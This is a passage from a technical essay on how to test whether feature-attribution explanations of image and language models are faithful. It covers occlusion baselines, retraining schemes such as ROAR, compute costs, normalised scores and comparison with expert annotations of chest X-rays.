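They also measured how well each baseline removed information, using how far the network's logits fell as the filler covered more of the image. The baselines that removed more information also produced more unusual images, and none of the eleven did well on both counts. The network often assigned images made entirely of filler to a class with high confidence, so a black or noisy rectangle that looks empty to a person can still count as evidence for a class.

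On a vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches, deletion was as unreliable as before, but insertion depended more on the baseline than it had with ResNet50. This comparison used nine baselines and 6,000 explanations. It shows that the insertion test is not always stable when the baseline changes.

### Why even a linear model gives different winners

It would be natural to blame all this on neural networks behaving erratically on strange images. Picard and colleagues show that the problem also arises in a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum:

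$$f(x) = b + w_1x_1 + \dots + w_dx_d.$$

In such a model, hiding feature $i$ lowers the output by some amount $\Delta_i$, regardless of which other features are already hidden. If the features disappear in the order $\pi$, the first one is missing at all $d$ steps of the deletion test, the second at $d-1$ steps, and so on. The deletion score is therefore

$$\text{Deletion}(\pi) = f(x) - \frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}(d-k+1)\,\Delta_{\pi_k}.$$

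The score is lowest when the largest drop gets the largest multiplier, so the best order runs from the largest drop $\Delta_i$ to the smallest. But $\Delta_i$ depends on what replaces the feature. If the tester replaces the feature with zero, the drop is $w_ix_i$. If the tester replaces it with its average value $r_i$, the drop is $w_i(x_i - r_i)$. If the tester keeps the feature and adds noise that lowers it by $m$ on average, the expected drop is $w_im$, which doesn't depend on $x_i$.

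Each of these quantities suits different attribution methods. In a linear model, single-feature occlusion and integrated gradients, both with a zero baseline, give $w_ix_i$, as does the gradient multiplied by the input. RISE ranks the features in the same order, and all four methods are optimal when the filler is zero. The plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input, both give $w_i$ and are optimal for noise that lowers the features.

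(Picard and colleagues state the second result for noise between 0 and 1 added to the feature, which has the wrong sign. Such noise raises a feature by 0.5 on average, so the best order would start with the smallest weight. The order still depends only on the weights, which is what their argument needs.)

Suppose feature A has value 1 and weight 3, feature B has value 4 and weight 1, and $b$ is zero. The full output is 7.

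| What replaces a hidden feature | Drop from hiding A | Drop from hiding B | Deletion score, A first | Deletion score, B first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 3 | 4 | 2.00 | **1.50** |
| Its average value (0.5 for A, 3 for B) | 1.5 | 1 | **5.00** | 5.25 |
| Its own value, lowered by 0.5 on average | 1.5 | 0.5 | **5.25** | 5.75 |

Lower is better, so B should come first in the top row and A in the other two. Unlike the three-feature model, this model has no duplicate features, and for any one filler, deletion and insertion favour the same order. Unfamiliar inputs are not a problem either, because the model applies the same formula everywhere. The best order changes because the score measures something different with each of the three fillers. With the first, it measures how much the feature contributes compared with zero, and with the second, how much it contributes compared with a typical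 value.

A replacement that always produced a realistic input would deal with the out-of-distribution objection, but the ranking would still depend on which realistic input it produced. *On the Disagreement in Perturbation-based xAI* (2026), a study of flood detection from radar images, cites advice by Mamalakis and colleagues to choose the baseline according to what the explanation is for. For a refused loan, replacing the applicant's income with the average income of approved applicants may be more useful than replacing it with zero. A lender with a different question could reasonably choose another baseline.

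### Hiding words from a language model

Text has no equivalent of a grey patch in an image, but testers can delete words or replace them with others. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) compared these options on seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. They kept the 20% of tokens with the highest attribution scores and hid the rest, either by deleting them and closing the gaps or by retrieval infill. Retrieval infill replaces the hidden tokens with passages from other examples in the data set, after filtering out words that give away the label.

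They measured how much of the model's confidence survives:

$$\text{retention} = \frac{s(\text{kept tokens}) - s(\text{empty})}{s(\text{full text}) - s(\text{empty})}.$$

In their illustration, a model gives "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. With only "gorgeous" and "seductive" left, the probability is 0.72, and for an empty input it is 0.50. Keeping the two words therefore preserves 0.22 of the 0.28 increase over the empty input, or 79%.

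The 79% figure is hard to interpret by itself, because other pairs of words might do as well. Basu and Chakraborty therefore repeat the test with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens, hiding the rest in the same way. The attribution's win rate is the share of these random sets that it beats, and chance would give 50%. If cutting up a sentence damages every prediction by about the same amount, the comparison cancels out that damage.

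The largest gap between the two ways of hiding text was 44 percentage points, for Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, where a model judges how one sentence bears on the truth of another.

| Attribution (Llama 3.2, e-SNLI) | Win rate when the other tokens are cut out | Win rate with retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Gradient | 83.7% | 83.4% |

A tester who deleted words would slightly prefer attention, but one who used infill would conclude that attention was worse than chance and the gradient was excellent. The gradient's win rate hardly changed between the two tests, so infill can't simply be the harsher one here.

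Gaps of this size were rare. Across 21 combinations of model and data set with short texts, all using attention, the median gap was 1.7 points and the mean was 4.6. Cutting words out gave the higher win rate in about two-thirds of these combinations. On IMDB, a collection of longer film reviews, infill gave the higher win rate for most models, and raised the rate for attention in Llama 3.2 from 71.3% to 91.8%. Basu and Chakraborty suggest that cutting four-fifths of a long review leaves a badly degraded text, whereas infill preserves the review's length.

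A third option, replacing the hidden tokens with a special token for unknown words, did much worse. In a test of GPT-2, an older language model, on a sample of 100 sentences, the win rate for attention fell from 59.8% to 12.9%. Models such as GPT-2 generate text one token at a time and do not learn to treat such placeholders as blanks, so a baseline that works for one type of language model can be meaningless for another.

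Random controls also reveal failures that can't be seen from a raw score. When words were cut out, 18 of the 56 English combinations had a win rate below 50%. In one set of examples, the gradient gave its highest score to "a" and ignored words such as "gorgeous". But two of the 18 had win rates of 49.4% and 49.6%, which are weak evidence of being worse than chance. The confidence intervals that Basu and Chakraborty give for selected results extend up to 5.5 points either side.

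They say that comparing with random sets cancels out-of-distribution effects, but their results suggest that it cancels only part of them, since the 44-point gap remained after the comparison. It cancels them fully only if the damage is the same whichever tokens are kept. Two adjacent adjectives and two scattered prepositions are quite different fragments, and a model may handle one better than the other for reasons unrelated to their importance in the full sentence. With infill, the borrowed text may also push the model towards another answer. In the film example, the new words include "slow" and "familiar", so "gorgeous" and "seductive" have to outweigh them as well as stand in for the original sentence.

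Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting both results and treating agreement as stronger evidence. Attention in Qwen 2.5, for example, scored 77.3% and 77.5% on e-SNLI. The recommendation is sensible, but they offer little evidence for it. Both tests gave a win rate of 0% to four attributions that they considered clearly unfaithful. The four looked wrong because they ranked "a" above an adjective, which is a judgement about plausibility. The "genuinely faithful" cases that they offer for comparison also lack independent confirmation, since the only evidence for them is high win rates on the same two tests.

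### How much each attribution leaves in the input

So far, the attributions in each comparison have hidden the same number of features. With the partial hiding proposed by Zhao and Aletras, the amount hidden can differ, because the attribution score sets the probability of keeping part of a word. An attribution with high scores overall leaves more of the text in place, which usually keeps the output closer to the original.

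In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) found this effect in a later version of the test, adapted to decoder-only models such as GPT-2. This version keeps each word's vector whole with a probability equal to the word's score and otherwise sets it to zero, so the expected number of words kept is the sum of the scores. On film reviews with a Llama model, six established attribution methods kept between 8 and 21 words on average, while random scores kept 80. On soft sufficiency, where higher is better in this version, random scores reached 0.132 and the best of the six methods reached 0.089. Only Grad-ELLM, the method Huang and Chan propose, did better than random, at 0.138, and it kept 62 words.

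They correct for this by raising every score to a power $\alpha$, chosen separately for each attribution so that the average equals a common target $\pi$:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha} = \pi.$$

Here $m$ is the number of words and $s_i$ is the score of word $i$, between 0 and 1. A power below 1 raises the scores and a power above 1 lowers them, but neither changes their order. The test now keeps the same expected number of words for every attribution. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of $\pi$ from 0.05 to 0.95 and report the area under the resulting curve.

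The three-feature model shows what the correction does. If feature $i$ survives with probability $s_i$, the expected target score is $0.2 + 0.6\,[1-(1-s_1)(1-s_2)] + 0.1s_3$. The next table compares the Shapley values, the same values multiplied by three, and a flat attribution that gives every feature 0.8 and so does not rank them. Higher is better.

| Attribution | Features kept on average | Expected target score | Expected target score at $\pi = 0.5$ |
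|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values: 0.3, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.516 | 0.727 |
| Tripled: 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 2.1 | 0.824 | 0.761 |
| Flat: 0.8, 0.8, 0.8 | 2.4 | **0.856** | 0.700 |

Without the correction, the flat attribution ranks first because it keeps the most features. When each attribution keeps 1.5 features on average, the flat one comes last, as it should. The other two still get different results, even though they assign the same relative importance to each feature, because the power that equalises their averages changes the spacing between their scores. The correction equalises how much information is kept, but the result still depends partly on scale unless the tester first rescales all the attributions to a common range.

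On real data, the correction largely worked as Huang and Chan intended for soft sufficiency, with random scores now averaging lowest on both language models they tested, Llama and Mistral. Soft comprehensiveness remained less convincing, since random scores still beat three of the eight attribution methods on one model and two on the other. In the curves for SST2, a set of short film-review sentences, the methods beat random scores only when $\pi$ was above about 0.5. Huang and Chan don't know whether this is because the models need more context to do the task or because the attributions put the top words in the wrong order.

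Grad-ELLM had the best average soft comprehensiveness on both models, but on one of them its lead, with an average of 0.919, depended on a single data set. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, it scored 2.398, which means that hiding part of the text moved the output more than twice as far as hiding all of it. That looks more like the model's reaction to a strange input than a measure of how much evidence disappeared. Averaged over the other four data sets, Grad-ELLM scored 0.550, behind attention at 0.567. Huang and Chan also used results on these same measures to choose how many of the model's layers Grad-ELLM uses, which gives it a further advantage. They acknowledge that input with zeroed word vectors may still be unlike natural text, however many vectors are kept.

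### Averaging, controls and disclosure

Defenders of occlusion tests can reply that the tests are still useful despite these problems. Testers can average over several baselines, compare the results with those for random attributions when inputs are hidden in the same way, and state which baseline they used. Each of these steps helps and is easy to adopt.

Averaging prevents one unusual filler from deciding the result, but the average still depends on which fillers go into it. Stability can also depend on the choice of fillers. Blücher and colleagues proposed subtracting the deletion score from the insertion score, which gave steadier rankings on their set of fillers. When Picard and colleagues tried this measure with twelve attribution methods and ten fillers, including some that removed more information, it was as unstable as the scores it combines. An average can also hide disagreement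 between tests. The two win rates for attention in Llama 3.2 average 64.5%, which suggests a moderately faithful attribution, although it did very well on one test and worse than chance on the other.

Random controls show whether an attribution beats chance under a given way of hiding features, but not whether that way of hiding them is appropriate. For images, the shape of the control also matters, because randomly chosen pixels form a scattered mask, while a heatmap usually selects a compact region. The two masks can leak different information through their shapes and make the image unlike the training data in different ways. A fairer control for a compact heatmap would be a region of the same shape placed elsewhere, though that region might cover something important.

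Reporting the baseline lets others repeat the test and avoid comparing scores that came from different fillers, but it doesn't settle which filler to use. Picard and colleagues propose an image designed for each network so that the last layer before the output receives only zeros. This image removed information more efficiently than the standard baselines and stayed closer to the training distribution. But they do not show that the resulting rankings are more faithful, and the search for the image, which must be repeated for each network, may not find the best one. Other methods retrain the model on masked inputs, fill the gaps with a generative model or search for adversarial replacements, and these add computation and assumptions of their own.

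Disclosing the baseline also can't prevent a researcher from trying several and reporting the most favourable, or an optimiser from exploiting whichever one the test uses. Choosing the baseline before seeing any results would solve the first problem. For a claim that one method is better than another, it is more informative to repeat the comparison with a different baseline. If the ranking changes, each result applies only to the baseline that produced it.

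## What does a trustworthy test cost to run?

Repeating an occlusion test with a second baseline doubles the number of model runs, and comparing each attribution with 50 random ones multiplies it by 51. Whether such safeguards are practical depends on how much compute the basic test needs.

Testing an attribution takes computing time on top of the time needed to produce it. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, timed nine attribution methods on ImageNet classifiers. A gradient map took 0.008 seconds on average, while RISE, which runs the model thousands of times, took 12.8 seconds. A deletion test takes equally long for both maps, because it uses only their ranking of the pixels.

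### Counting the model runs

ImageNet classifiers commonly take images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 50,176 pixels, so removing one pixel per step takes 50,176 runs for one attribution. Each attribution method orders the pixels differently and produces different altered images, so testers can reuse almost nothing between methods. The table gives totals for ten methods and 1,000 images, assuming a graphics card that processes 1,000 images per second. Adding an insertion test would double every number.

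| Deletion test | Runs per attribution | Runs for 1,000 images and ten methods | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel per step | 50,176 | 501.8 million | 5.8 days |
| 224 pixels per step | 224 | 2.24 million | 37 minutes |
| One patch of 16 × 16 pixels per step | 196 | 1.96 million | 33 minutes |
| 20 random points on the one-pixel curve | 20 | 200,000 | 3 minutes |

Removing patches instead of single pixels changes the test, which no longer measures whether an attribution chose the right pixels within a patch. Sampling keeps the pixel order and estimates the same deletion score from fewer images. A program can remove the top 20,000 pixels at once and run the model on the result, without running it on the 19,999 images before it.

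Møller and colleagues give a bound on the error of such an estimate. Let $A$ be the exact score, $\hat A$ the average over $n$ points drawn at random without repetition, and $a$ and $b$ the lowest and highest values on the curve. Then

$$P\big(|\hat A - A| > t\big) \;\le\; 2\exp\!\left(\frac{-2nt^2}{\left(1-\frac{n-1}{d}\right)(b-a)^2}\right).$$

(They print $b-a$ without the square. That makes the bound needlessly loose for probabilities, whose range is at most 1, but it can make the bound false for logits, whose range can be larger.)

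Suppose a tester wants the estimate for one photograph to be within 0.05 of the exact score with 95% probability. With $d = 50{,}176$ and a range of 1, the formula gives $n = 728$, about a seventieth of the full curve. Keeping the error within 0.01 would take about 13,500 points. These figures assume the worst possible curve. A second bound in the same paper uses the standard deviation of the values instead. If that is 0.1, as it might be for a curve that falls early and then stays flat, 160 points are enough to keep the error within 0.05.

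A tester who wants only a method's average over many images needs far fewer points per image, because the sampling errors largely cancel. Values between 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of at most 0.5, so 20 random points on each of 1,000 images give the average a standard error of at most $0.5/\sqrt{20{,}000}$, or 0.0035. RISE and LIME differed by 0.014 on the deletion test that Petsiuk and colleagues ran, so even this small sample could probably separate them. The standard error doesn't include variation from the choice of images, and more sampling won't correct a misleading baseline. But the plain test needs little computation, contrary to the complaint that measuring faithfulness always needs a lot.

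### Finding the best possible score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing the best score any feature order could get on the same input. With $d$ features there are $d!$ orders to compare, which is 6 for three features, 479,001,600 for twelve, and a 366-digit number for 196 patches.

Counting every order overstates the number of model runs, because many orders share the same altered inputs. Twelve features have $2^{12}$, or 4,096, subsets, and a program that stores the model's output for each one can find the best order without running the model again. But 196 patches have about $10^{59}$ subsets, too many to run the model on each.

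Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues (2024), in *Normalized AOPC*, need both the best and the worst score, because they want to compare attributions across different models. The three-feature model shows why raw values of AOPC, the average fall in the target score, can mislead. When features 1 and 2 duplicate each other, the best order has an AOPC of 0.433 over the three removals, and the worst has 0.267. When the two features each add 0.3 independently, the limits are 0.533 and 0.4, and the mediocre order 1, 3, 2 gets 0.467. It therefore beats an order that could not have been better on its own model. Edin and colleagues rescale each score by its limits:

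$$\text{NAOPC} = \frac{\text{AOPC} - \text{lowest possible}}{\text{highest possible} - \text{lowest possible}}.$$

This gives 1 for the best order on the redundant model and 0.5 for the mediocre order on the other.

The limits also vary widely in real language models. For short Yelp reviews, Edin and colleagues found that the highest possible AOPC averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for one and poor for the other. They also found eleven studies at leading machine learning venues that had compared unnormalised scores across models.

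They tried every order only for texts of up to twelve features. For longer texts they used beam search, which builds orders one feature at a time and keeps only the $B$ best partial orders. Finding both limits takes about $BN^2$ model runs for $N$ features. With $B = 5$ and 100 features that is 50,000 runs, which took about a minute on an A100 graphics card for BERT, a fairly small language model. A text of 512 tokens took about ten minutes, so 1,000 such texts would take a week. The limits don't depend on the attribution method, so testers can compute them once for all methods.

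Beam search can miss the true extremes, which makes the range look narrower than it is. For most data sets, the limits stopped changing at $B = 5$, but the news data set AG-News needed $B = 1{,}000$ even though its texts are fairly short. Edin and colleagues suspect that the AG-News models respond only when several words are removed together, and a narrow search discards such combinations too early.

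Normalising changed the ranking of models much more than the ranking of attribution methods, as measured by Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Between raw and normalised comprehensiveness, the correlation for rankings of models ranged from 0.93 on IMDB film reviews to 0.25 on AG-News. For sufficiency, it ranged from 0.43 to 1. For rankings of attribution methods, it never fell below 0.81 on either measure. This is expected, since on any single input the same two limits rescale every method's score without changing their order. Someone choosing between attribution methods for one model can therefore usually skip the search, but it is needed to support a claim that one model is easier to explain than another.

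### Retraining the model

Even a normalised score can't show whether the output changed because the hidden features mattered or because the altered input was strange. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) tried to remove this doubt with ROAR ("remove and retrain") in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*.

1. Train a classifier and compute an attribution for every image in the training and test sets.
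2. Replace the top-ranked 10% of pixels in each image with the average colour, and make further copies of the data set with 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% replaced.
3. Train a new classifier from scratch on each copy.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images.

The new classifier was trained on images containing the filler, so the filler itself should no longer cause errors. If its accuracy is still much lower, the missing pixels probably carried information about the class.

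Hooker and colleagues applied ROAR to 18 attribution methods, counting variants, on three image collections. With five removal levels, this made 270 altered data sets, and they trained five networks on each, or 1,350 in all. They also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, bringing the total to 2,700. ROAR also needs attributions for the whole training set. For ImageNet that means 1.33 million per method, which would take RISE about 198 days on one graphics card at the speed Møller and colleagues measured. *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019) used a smaller version with eight methods, five levels and three repeats. Its 120 trainings were still too many for ImageNet, so it reported results only on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny images.

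Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that discards negative signals as it passes them back through the network) all did worse than a random order on every dataset and at every removal level. Only two families of methods, SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad, clearly beat the random order. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of an image. SmoothGrad-Squared then averages the squares of those gradients, while VarGrad takes their variance.

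Hooker and colleagues also showed how much retraining matters. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet pictures, the original network's accuracy fell from 76.68% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such pictures reached 63.53%. The pictures therefore still contained most of the information about the class, and the original network failed because it couldn't use it.

### Does ROAR test the right model?

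ROAR's main weakness is that it never tests the model whose attributions it grades. If every horse picture has a source tag in both lower corners and a classifier reads only the left one, a faithful attribution highlights the left tag. ROAR removes that tag from every picture and trains a new classifier, which learns to read the right tag. Accuracy stays high, so the faithful attribution gets a bad grade. *GANMEX* (2020) objects more generally that ROAR indicates how well a method finds the key features of the data set, rather than those of a particular model.

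Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the retrained model is a different model from the original. They argue that a fall in accuracy still makes it very likely that the removed pixels were informative to the original, and that testing several removal levels can reveal redundancy. But finding that two tags are redundant doesn't show which one the original classifier used.

One of Hooker and colleagues' own experiments illustrates the problem. They generated data with 16 features, only four of which depend on the label, and removed the other 12 first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly. With retraining, it didn't fall until they started removing the four informative features, which they took as evidence for ROAR. In their formula, however, all 16 features share a common noise term. The linear model they fitted can use the 12 uninformative features to cancel that noise, so it depends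 on them. ROAR correctly showed that a retrained model can do as well without those 12 features, but the test without retraining was also correct in showing that the original model needed them.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme*, identify another flaw, which they call the sign issue. ROAR removes the pixels with the highest scores first, so pixels with large negative scores remain. These pixels can still be related to the class. Suppose a classifier chooses between kite and eagle with logits of 2 and 1, which makes the probability of "kite" 0.73. A wing-shaped patch then adds 0.5 to the kite logit and 1.5 to the eagle logit. Both logits are now 2.5 and the probability of "kite" falls to 0.5, so the patch gets a negative attribution for "kite" even though it raised the kite logit. ROAR leaves such patches in the image, and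 the retrained network can learn from them.

This would explain part of the original result, because SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad never give negative scores. It can't explain all of it, since the three failing methods did only slightly better than random when Hooker and colleagues squared the methods' scores without averaging over noisy copies.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the top-ranked features instead of removing them, and training the existing network a little further (fine-tuning) instead of retraining it from scratch. KAFT-C, the version that needs the least compute, adjusts only the last layer. With a tenth of the data and a tenth of the training rounds, it is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The resulting network also stays closer to the original because its other layers don't change.

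On three small image collections, the three gradient-based methods that Cai and colleagues tested again did worse than random under ROAR. Under the new tests, integrated gradients consistently came first, as they had expected from theory. This is weak support, because the test fills hidden pixels with the same baseline that integrated gradients uses, and a shared baseline can favour a method even on a linear model. On ImageNet, integrated gradients scored 21.50 with ResNet50 but only 3.31 with Swin-T, a transformer, where it was barely distinguishable from random. Here Cai and colleagues trust the test and look for faults in integrated gradients, whereas they had treated the method's poor result under ROAR as evidence against ROAR. They may be right both times, but then they can't validate the test by its agreement with theory.

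The reverse test also has a mixed record. When Hooker and colleagues kept the top-ranked pixels and retrained from scratch, nearly all the methods fell within a narrow range, so the researchers concluded that the test distinguished poorly between them.

### Cheaper repairs

Researchers have since tried to make altered inputs less misleading without thousands of trainings. The table sets ROAR and KAFT-C beside five alternatives.

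| Test | What happens to hidden features | Extra cost | Model tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROAR | Average colour, with retraining | A full training per method, level and repeat | A new one each time |
| KAFT-C | Baseline value, with fine-tuning of the last layer | About 1% of a full retraining each time | The original except for its last layer |
| ROAD | Noisy blend of neighbouring pixels | A small calculation per altered image | The original |
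| F-Fidelity | Masking that fine-tuning has made familiar | One fine-tuning per model | A fine-tuned copy |
| In-domain single deletion | One blank patch that fine-tuning has made familiar | One fine-tuning per model, about 7 hours for ResNet50 | A fine-tuned copy |
| FUD | Realistic content from an image generator | A few seconds per altered image | The original |
| AIM | Values from an adversarial copy of the image | One attack per image | The original |

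*A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* tested how well ROAD's filler hides the mask by training a second network to tell filled pixels from original ones. The network made many more mistakes with ROAD's filler than with a fixed value. On CIFAR-10, the test without retraining agreed so well with the retrained version that the paper dropped retraining. Skipping retraining saves a great deal of time, but the agreement shows only that ROAD reproduces the results of a retraining test, whose validity is in doubt. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports that ROAR and ROAD share a persistent bias related to how blurry the attributions are.

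F-Fidelity fine-tunes the model with random masks that don't depend on any attribution, so one fine-tuned copy serves for every method. *F-Fidelity* (2024) provides a more useful type of evidence by checking the test on attributions whose correct ranking is known in advance. The researchers made these attributions by adding increasing amounts of random noise to one method's output. F-Fidelity recovered the ranking better than existing tests did on images, time series and text. Detecting added noise is easier than choosing between two different methods, though, so a test that recovers this ranking could still choose badly between methods.

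Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2024) describe in-domain single deletion in *Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models*. They divide a picture into a small number of patches, usually 16, blank out one patch at a time, and record the fall in the logit. They then compute the rank correlation between these falls and the attribution's total score in each patch. Before the test, they fine-tune the network on training images, half of which have one random patch missing, so that pictures with a blank patch resemble its training data. Because the missing patch is chosen at random, its position can't reveal the class.

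This design also takes little compute. The 16 drops are the same whichever attribution method is being graded, so 17 model runs per image are enough to compare any number of methods. Hesse and colleagues compared 23. Fine-tuning barely changed ResNet50's accuracy on intact images, which went from 76.12% to 76.92%. When the patch whose removal did the most damage was missing, accuracy rose from 41.94% to 53.97%, which suggests that a good part of the damage had come from the model's unfamiliarity with images that have missing patches.

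Single deletion takes less computation because it ignores combinations of patches. In the redundant three-feature model, it would treat 0, 0 and 0.1 as the correct importances and penalise any attribution that ranked the two duplicates above feature 3. Hesse and colleagues defend the simplification by arguing that every explanation short of the model itself is an approximation, and that no single level of detail is correct. That is reasonable, but their scores then apply to only one meaning of importance. They also found, contrary to earlier work, that signed attributions often did better than absolute values, so whether it is better to keep the minus signs can depend on the test.

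*Faithfulness Under the Distribution* (FUD; Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2026) takes the most computing time of the alternatives that leave the model unchanged. It fills the hidden region of an image with noise, then has a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in small steps, complete that region while the visible pixels stay fixed. At three seconds per image, completing 1,000 images at nine removal levels for ten attribution methods would take 75 hours, whereas running the classifier on them would take a minute and a half.

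FUD produces more realistic pictures than the insertion and deletion tests. Zhu and colleagues measured this with a detector of unusual inputs, on a scale where 0.5 means it is guessing and 1 means it always tells altered pictures from real ones. It scored 0.90 on pictures from the insertion and deletion tests and 0.69 on those from FUD. The classifier's confidence also fell more steadily as FUD removed features. A steadier fall doesn't necessarily mean the test is more accurate, because confidence should rise when a test removes something that counted against the class, but Zhu and colleagues treat it as a sign of reliability.

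FUD's generator also has to avoid recreating the missing object. It does this by following the classifier's gradient away from the predicted class, which makes the filler slightly adversarial as well as realistic. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that this could destabilise the test if only unimportant features remained, so they keep only the highest-ranked features.

*AIM* (Hsieh, Fang and Wei, 2026) hides a feature by replacing its value with the one from an adversarial copy of the input, made through small changes chosen to increase the model's error. Each image needs only one adversarial copy, which can be reused for every attribution and removal level. Making that copy requires the model's gradients, so the test doesn't work on a system that returns only outputs.

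Hsieh and colleagues tested the measures on a random attribution, where removing the "most important" features first should do no more damage than removing the "least important" ones first. AIM generally came closer to this than zeros or a version of ROAD. They also ranked the attribution methods separately by each removal order. The two rankings agreed best under AIM in 30 of 48 combinations of data, model and feature type, although for images its lead over ROAD was only five to four. They caution that consistent rankings can still be biased.

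In a summary of six domains, covering images, sound and brain recordings, AIM never chose the same best attribution method as either of the other two tests. Those two, zeros and the ROAD variant, agreed with each other in four domains. AIM may be the only test that is right, or it may measure something else. A small adversarial change shows where the model is easy to disturb, as a gradient does, but the model's present output may depend mainly on other features.

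All these tests either change the input in a questionable way or change the model. A developer who controls the model can avoid both problems by fine-tuning it on masked inputs before release, so that the tested model is the one people use. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) did this with RoBERTa, a language model, and found no loss of performance on any of 16 data sets.

### Long prompts

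Testing takes even more compute when language models read long documents. The simplest test of a prompt is leave-one-out, which applies single-feature occlusion to pieces of the prompt. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) scores each piece by how far the log-probability of the response falls when that piece is removed.

Testing a prompt of 100,000 tokens one token at a time takes 100,000 altered runs, each of which processes nearly the whole prompt, for a total of about ten billion tokens for one response. Doubling the length of the prompt doubles both the number of runs and the length of each, so the computation at least quadruples. Dividing the prompt into 200 passages of 500 tokens reduces the number of altered runs to 200, but doesn't reveal which words in a passage mattered.

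Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate all the token scores together from a small number of more elaborate calculations, which use derivatives of the model. The number of calculations needed for an error tolerance $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$, however long the prompt is. Ten times the precision therefore takes slightly more than ten times as many calculations. They also prove that no method limited to such calculations can do fundamentally better. The method relies on the model responding stably to removals. Liaw and colleagues found signs of this stability in their experiments, but evaluated the method itself only on a small retrieval task.

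Two passages that state the same fact can both get leave-one-out scores near zero, and calculating the scores faster doesn't fix this. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* adds a rule that treats a passage with a below-average share of the total score as something the model mostly knew already. Under that rule, a fact the model learned only from the prompt could count as prior knowledge because the prompt stated it twice.

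## Can experts, or a task with a known answer, supply the ground truth?

Every test so far has involved altering the input, the model or both to grade an attribution. A tester who already knew which features mattered could instead compare the attribution with that answer. Experts might supply the answer by marking the parts of an input that justify its label. Researchers can also build a task, and sometimes the model as well, so that they know in advance which parts matter.

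### Scoring agreement with experts

In the pointing game, a tester checks whether the pixel with the highest attribution score lies inside the region an expert marked. The hit rate is the share of images where it does.

Intersection over union (IoU) compares whole regions. The tester picks a cut-off that turns the heatmap into a region $A$ and compares it with the expert's region $E$:

$$\text{IoU} = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|A \cup E|}.$$

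For text, testers more often report token F1, which combines precision (the share of highlighted words that the expert also marked) with recall (the share of the expert's words that the attribution highlighted):

$$P = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|A|}, \qquad R = \frac{|A \cap E|}{|E|}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

Suppose a radiologist marks a lesion that covers 12 patches of an X-ray, and the heatmap highlights 20 patches, 8 of them inside the lesion. Together the two regions cover 24 patches, so the IoU is 8/24, or 0.33. Precision is 0.4, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.5. The pointing game result depends only on whether the brightest patch is one of the 8 inside the lesion.

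The measures can therefore disagree. *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2021) shows a heatmap whose IoU with the radiologists' outline is only 0.078, although its brightest pixel is a hit. In another example, the outline has an IoU of 0.682 but the chosen point misses.

IoU also depends heavily on size. If the heatmap highlights 20 patches and the lesion covers 2, the IoU can't exceed 0.1 even when the heatmap covers the whole lesion. This matters for Grad-CAM, a popular method, because it computes a coarse map from the last convolutional layer of an image network and enlarges it to fit the picture.

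### Radiologists and chest X-rays

Saporta and colleagues compared seven attribution methods with radiologists on CheXpert, a large public collection of chest X-rays. They trained groups of 30 networks to detect ten findings, such as fluid around the lungs. Two radiologists outlined each finding to provide the reference. Three other radiologists independently outlined the same findings, which gave a human score on the same scale as the heatmaps' scores.

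Grad-CAM generally came closest to the reference but still did worse than the second group of radiologists. In the July 2022 version of the study, its IoU was 26.6% lower on average (95% confidence interval 18.1% to 35.0%) and its hit rate was 29.4% lower (15.0% to 43.2%). The gap was widest for lung lesions, where its IoU was 76.2% lower. It tended to be larger for findings that were small, had complex shapes or appeared several times in one X-ray.

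For two findings, Grad-CAM matched the reference outlines significantly better than the second group of radiologists did. On consolidation, where fluid or other material fills part of the lung, its IoU was 56.1% higher than theirs. Grad-CAM could score higher only because the two groups had drawn noticeably different outlines, so a single expert's outline is an uncertain reference for a finding like this one.

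The results for support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, are harder to explain. The networks detected them very well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.969, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. But Grad-CAM had an IoU of 0.163 and a hit rate of 0.357, so its brightest pixel usually missed the device. The networks may have relied on something that often accompanies a device, or Grad-CAM's map may be too coarse to trace a thin tube. Saporta and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether poor agreement comes from the model or the attribution method. They counted only correctly classified X-rays to keep classification errors from lowering the scores, but a network can classify an X-ray correctly using the wrong evidence.

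### What the marks cost

ERASER, DeYoung and colleagues' collection of text data sets, includes the time and cost of the marking. The agreement column gives Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when annotators agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree completely.

| Texts | Annotators per text | Time per text | Pay | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 2 fluent English speakers | 5 minutes | $8.50 an hour | 0.71 |
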